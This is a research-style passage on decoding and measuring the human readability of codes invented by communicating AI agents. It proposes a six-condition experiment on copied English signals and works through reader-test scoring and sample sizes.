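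Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) did without such records in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*. They trained a translation system on the agents' messages about photographs and a separate collection of English captions, without indicating which message went with which caption. The translations usually captured the main subject of the photograph but missed or invented details, as in one that ended with "and a mouse" when there was no mouse. The translations had BLEU scores between 6 and 9 out of 100, compared with 0.07 for messages from untrained agents. These scores are low, but the same system scored only 5.65 when it translated Chinese captions.

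They found that how well a photograph's code could be translated in one training run did not predict how well it could be translated in another, so each run probably needs its own decoder. Codes were easiest to translate when the agents' task was to tell apart photographs from different categories, and hardest when the photographs came from the same broad category, such as animals.

ASRD, the method of Vanderplaetse and colleagues, produces rules rather than translations. It groups messages by a property of the picture, looks for positions where the symbol is the same throughout a group, and discards those where it is the same in every message. In one code with ten-symbol messages, seven positions never changed. The other three conveyed something about the two shapes in the picture, such as whether both were filled in, but not where one was relative to the other. A translator that always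 writes a complete English sentence could easily hide such a gap. However, someone has to label the relevant properties first, and the method struggles with codes in which each message stands for one whole concept. The researchers didn't test whether the rules helped people.

Language models may make decoding easier. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes showing a language model examples of messages and the situations in which agents sent them, or training one directly on the messages, but reports no results for either. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), language models invented a code and wrote a short explanation in English with each message. These explanations need checking. In one sample, the agent wrote that "A B A" stands for a small red circle, although the target in that round was a small blue one.

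A fair test would therefore compare copied signals with an arbitrary code plus the best dictionary anyone can make for it. In the five-state game, that dictionary is trivial to make. If all states are equally common, an observer who can see both the signals and the states needs about 11 messages on average to see every signal once (5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) = 11.4). Copying would save very little work there. It should help more when codes are large, when they change so often that dictionaries go out of date, or when nobody has a record of what the speaker saw.

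### Six versions of one experiment

No experiment described so far combined copying, human signals, later training with rewards, and human readers. The proposed design below combines all four. Its numbers are illustrative.

A speaker sees water, food, fire, a snake or shelter, and a listener has to respond correctly. The agents start without knowing any language. They have ten signals, five that an outside source can also send and five spare ones. The listener can't tell whether a signal came from the source or the speaker.

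The agents also need a reason to abandon the source's code. Otherwise they would probably keep a code that already works, and the test would be too easy. So the source's signal for the most common state should be slow to send. Suppose agents see shelter 40% of the time and food 10%, and the signal for shelter takes three steps while the signal for food takes one. Swapping the two would save 2 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.6 steps per message. If each step reduces the agents' reward by 0.1, the swap gains them 0.06 per message, but a person who relies on the usual meanings would misunderstand half of the messages.

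Researchers would train separate groups of agents under six conditions.

| Condition | What it tests |
|---|---|
| No outside signals | How readable an invented code is |
| Outside signals with no human meaning, such as "zop" | Whether copying does anything for readers by itself |
| English words with their usual meanings | Whether copying human signals makes the code readable |
| The same words with every meaning moved | Whether familiar words mislead people |
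| Usual meanings, but the source stops halfway through | Whether a readable start is enough |
| Usual meanings plus continued training on human examples | How much more supervision achieves |

The fifth condition tests the case that Cope and McBurney left for future work, and adds readers. In the sixth, the examples have to outweigh the gain from swapping. The swap lowers A by 0.5 and raises R by 0.06, so with a total score of R + λA, as in the earlier calculation for supervision, the English code scores higher if λ is more than 0.12.

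For agents that haven't learned English, the second, third and fourth conditions are the same, provided that the sending times don't change. "Zop", "water" and a misplaced "fire" have no prior meaning for these agents, so researchers could train one set of agents and show different words to different readers. If the agents were language models, each condition would need its own training runs, because the models would already have learned what "water" means and might not readily use it for fire.

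### What to record

Readers should be people who have never seen the agents' messages. As in Lazaridou and colleagues' test, each reader would see a word and two pictures, and pick the picture the word refers to. All five states would appear equally often.

In this format, an intact English code should score close to 100%, and a code of nonsense words 50%. If every word has moved to another meaning, the score should be about 37.5%. In one case out of four, the wrong picture shows what the word means in English, so the reader picks it. In the other three, neither picture fits and the reader guesses. A score below 50% is therefore a sign that familiar words have changed their meaning. A test of agents alone would never reveal this change.

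Readers should also state how confident they are in each answer, because a familiar word with a changed meaning misleads people without their noticing. High average confidence in wrong answers distinguishes a dangerous code from one that is merely opaque.

A second group of readers would get a dictionary. For the agents that had no outside signals, researchers would compile it automatically from an earlier log of signals and states. If readers with this dictionary do as well as people who read copied English words without help, then copying has removed the need for a dictionary but has not made the language more readable.

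The researchers would record the agents' reward at the same time, since a code could stay readable only because the agents never got good at the task. They would also swap messages to check that listeners respond to the words according to their English meanings.

Researchers should run all of these tests at least three times: when reward first levels off, just before the source stops in the fifth condition, and after much longer training. In Cope and McBurney's gridworld, copying had only begun to decline when reward levelled off, so a single test at that point would measure copying near its peak.

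### How many runs and readers

Suppose researchers want to detect a difference between 68%, the score in Lazaridou and colleagues' test, and the 50% that people would get by guessing. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of judgements per condition:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))]² / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)².

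With p<sub>1</sub> = 0.68, p<sub>2</sub> = 0.5 and their average p̄ = 0.59, n is about 116.

This assumes that the judgements are independent, but those from the same training run are not. If the agents in one run have swapped "food" and "shelter", those words will mislead everyone who reads them. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, addresses the same problem with repeated samples, which understate the error when treated as independent.

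Researchers in education face it when they assign whole classes to a teaching method. As *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains, they multiply the sample by a design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of people in each class and ICC is the correlation between people in the same class. Here a training run takes the place of a class. With ten judgements per run and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 116 judgements become about 430, which takes 43 runs.

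The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Correlation within a run | Judgements per condition | Training runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 220 | 22 |
| 0.3 | 430 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 640 | 64 |

According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.2. They could be higher for agents' codes, because a whole run shares one dictionary, while pupils in a class still differ. A pilot study would give a better estimate.

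Hiring more readers does little to reduce the number of runs needed. With 50 judgements per run instead of ten, researchers would need about 1,820 judgements but still 37 runs. At a correlation of 0.3, they would need at least 35 runs however many readers they hired. Most of the agent experiments described earlier used three to ten runs per condition, which would be too few here even if the correlation were zero.

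Using so few runs can mislead in other ways too. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), researchers trained agents ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two sets of five. The two sets differed significantly.

The same 43 runs would also be enough to compare rewards fairly precisely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that if results vary by about five percentage points from run to run, detecting a three-point difference takes 44 runs per condition and detecting a two-point difference takes 99. Cope and McBurney's teams without shared signals varied much more than those with them, so a pilot study should also measure the variation between runs.

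Six conditions with 43 runs each make 258 runs. If the agents know no English, three of the conditions can share the same 43 runs, which reduces the total to 172. Training small agents this many times is cheap, and the readers would probably cost more. Each round of testing would take about 2,600 judgements, not counting those from readers with dictionaries.

Researchers would have to choose their main comparisons in advance. If they made five and held each to a 1% risk of a false alarm, they would need 64 runs per condition instead of 43. Detecting a smaller effect, such as the difference between 60% and 50%, would take about 143 runs.

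### Which results would settle it

The most important scores are those of the people who read English words without a dictionary. The table gives four clear patterns.

| Usual meanings, early | Usual meanings, end | Source removed, end | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | Copying makes the code readable, and it stays readable |
| 95% | 95% | 50% | The code is readable only as long as the source keeps sending |
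| 95% | 50% | 50% | Copying makes only the start of training readable |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Copying does not make the code readable |

The first pattern would fully support the hypothesis as long as the agents also earned about as much reward as agents that invented their own code. If they earned much less, copying would have made the code readable but worsened performance, and agents under stronger pressure might not keep the copied code.

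The last pattern would refute the hypothesis, most clearly if the agents used the English words often, because they would then have copied the form of the signals without their meaning. If they hardly used the words, the experiment would instead show that the source gave them too little reason to copy, and researchers should repeat it with a source that sends signals more often.

Scores might also fall in between. An average of 75% could mean that three of the five words kept their meanings in every run and two swapped, or that half of the runs were fully readable and the other half were nonsense. Researchers can tell these apart by looking at the scores for each word and each run. In the first case, every team of agents would mislead readers about some things, while in the second, a brief check would show which teams people could understand.

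A statistically clear result may also be too weak to be useful. At 68% accuracy, people would understand roughly a third of the messages and guess the rest. A sensible threshold would be 90%, which people would reach by understanding about 80% of the messages and guessing the others.

If the supervised agents stayed readable and the copying agents did not, the difference would be due to continued human examples. The translation experiments suggest this would happen.
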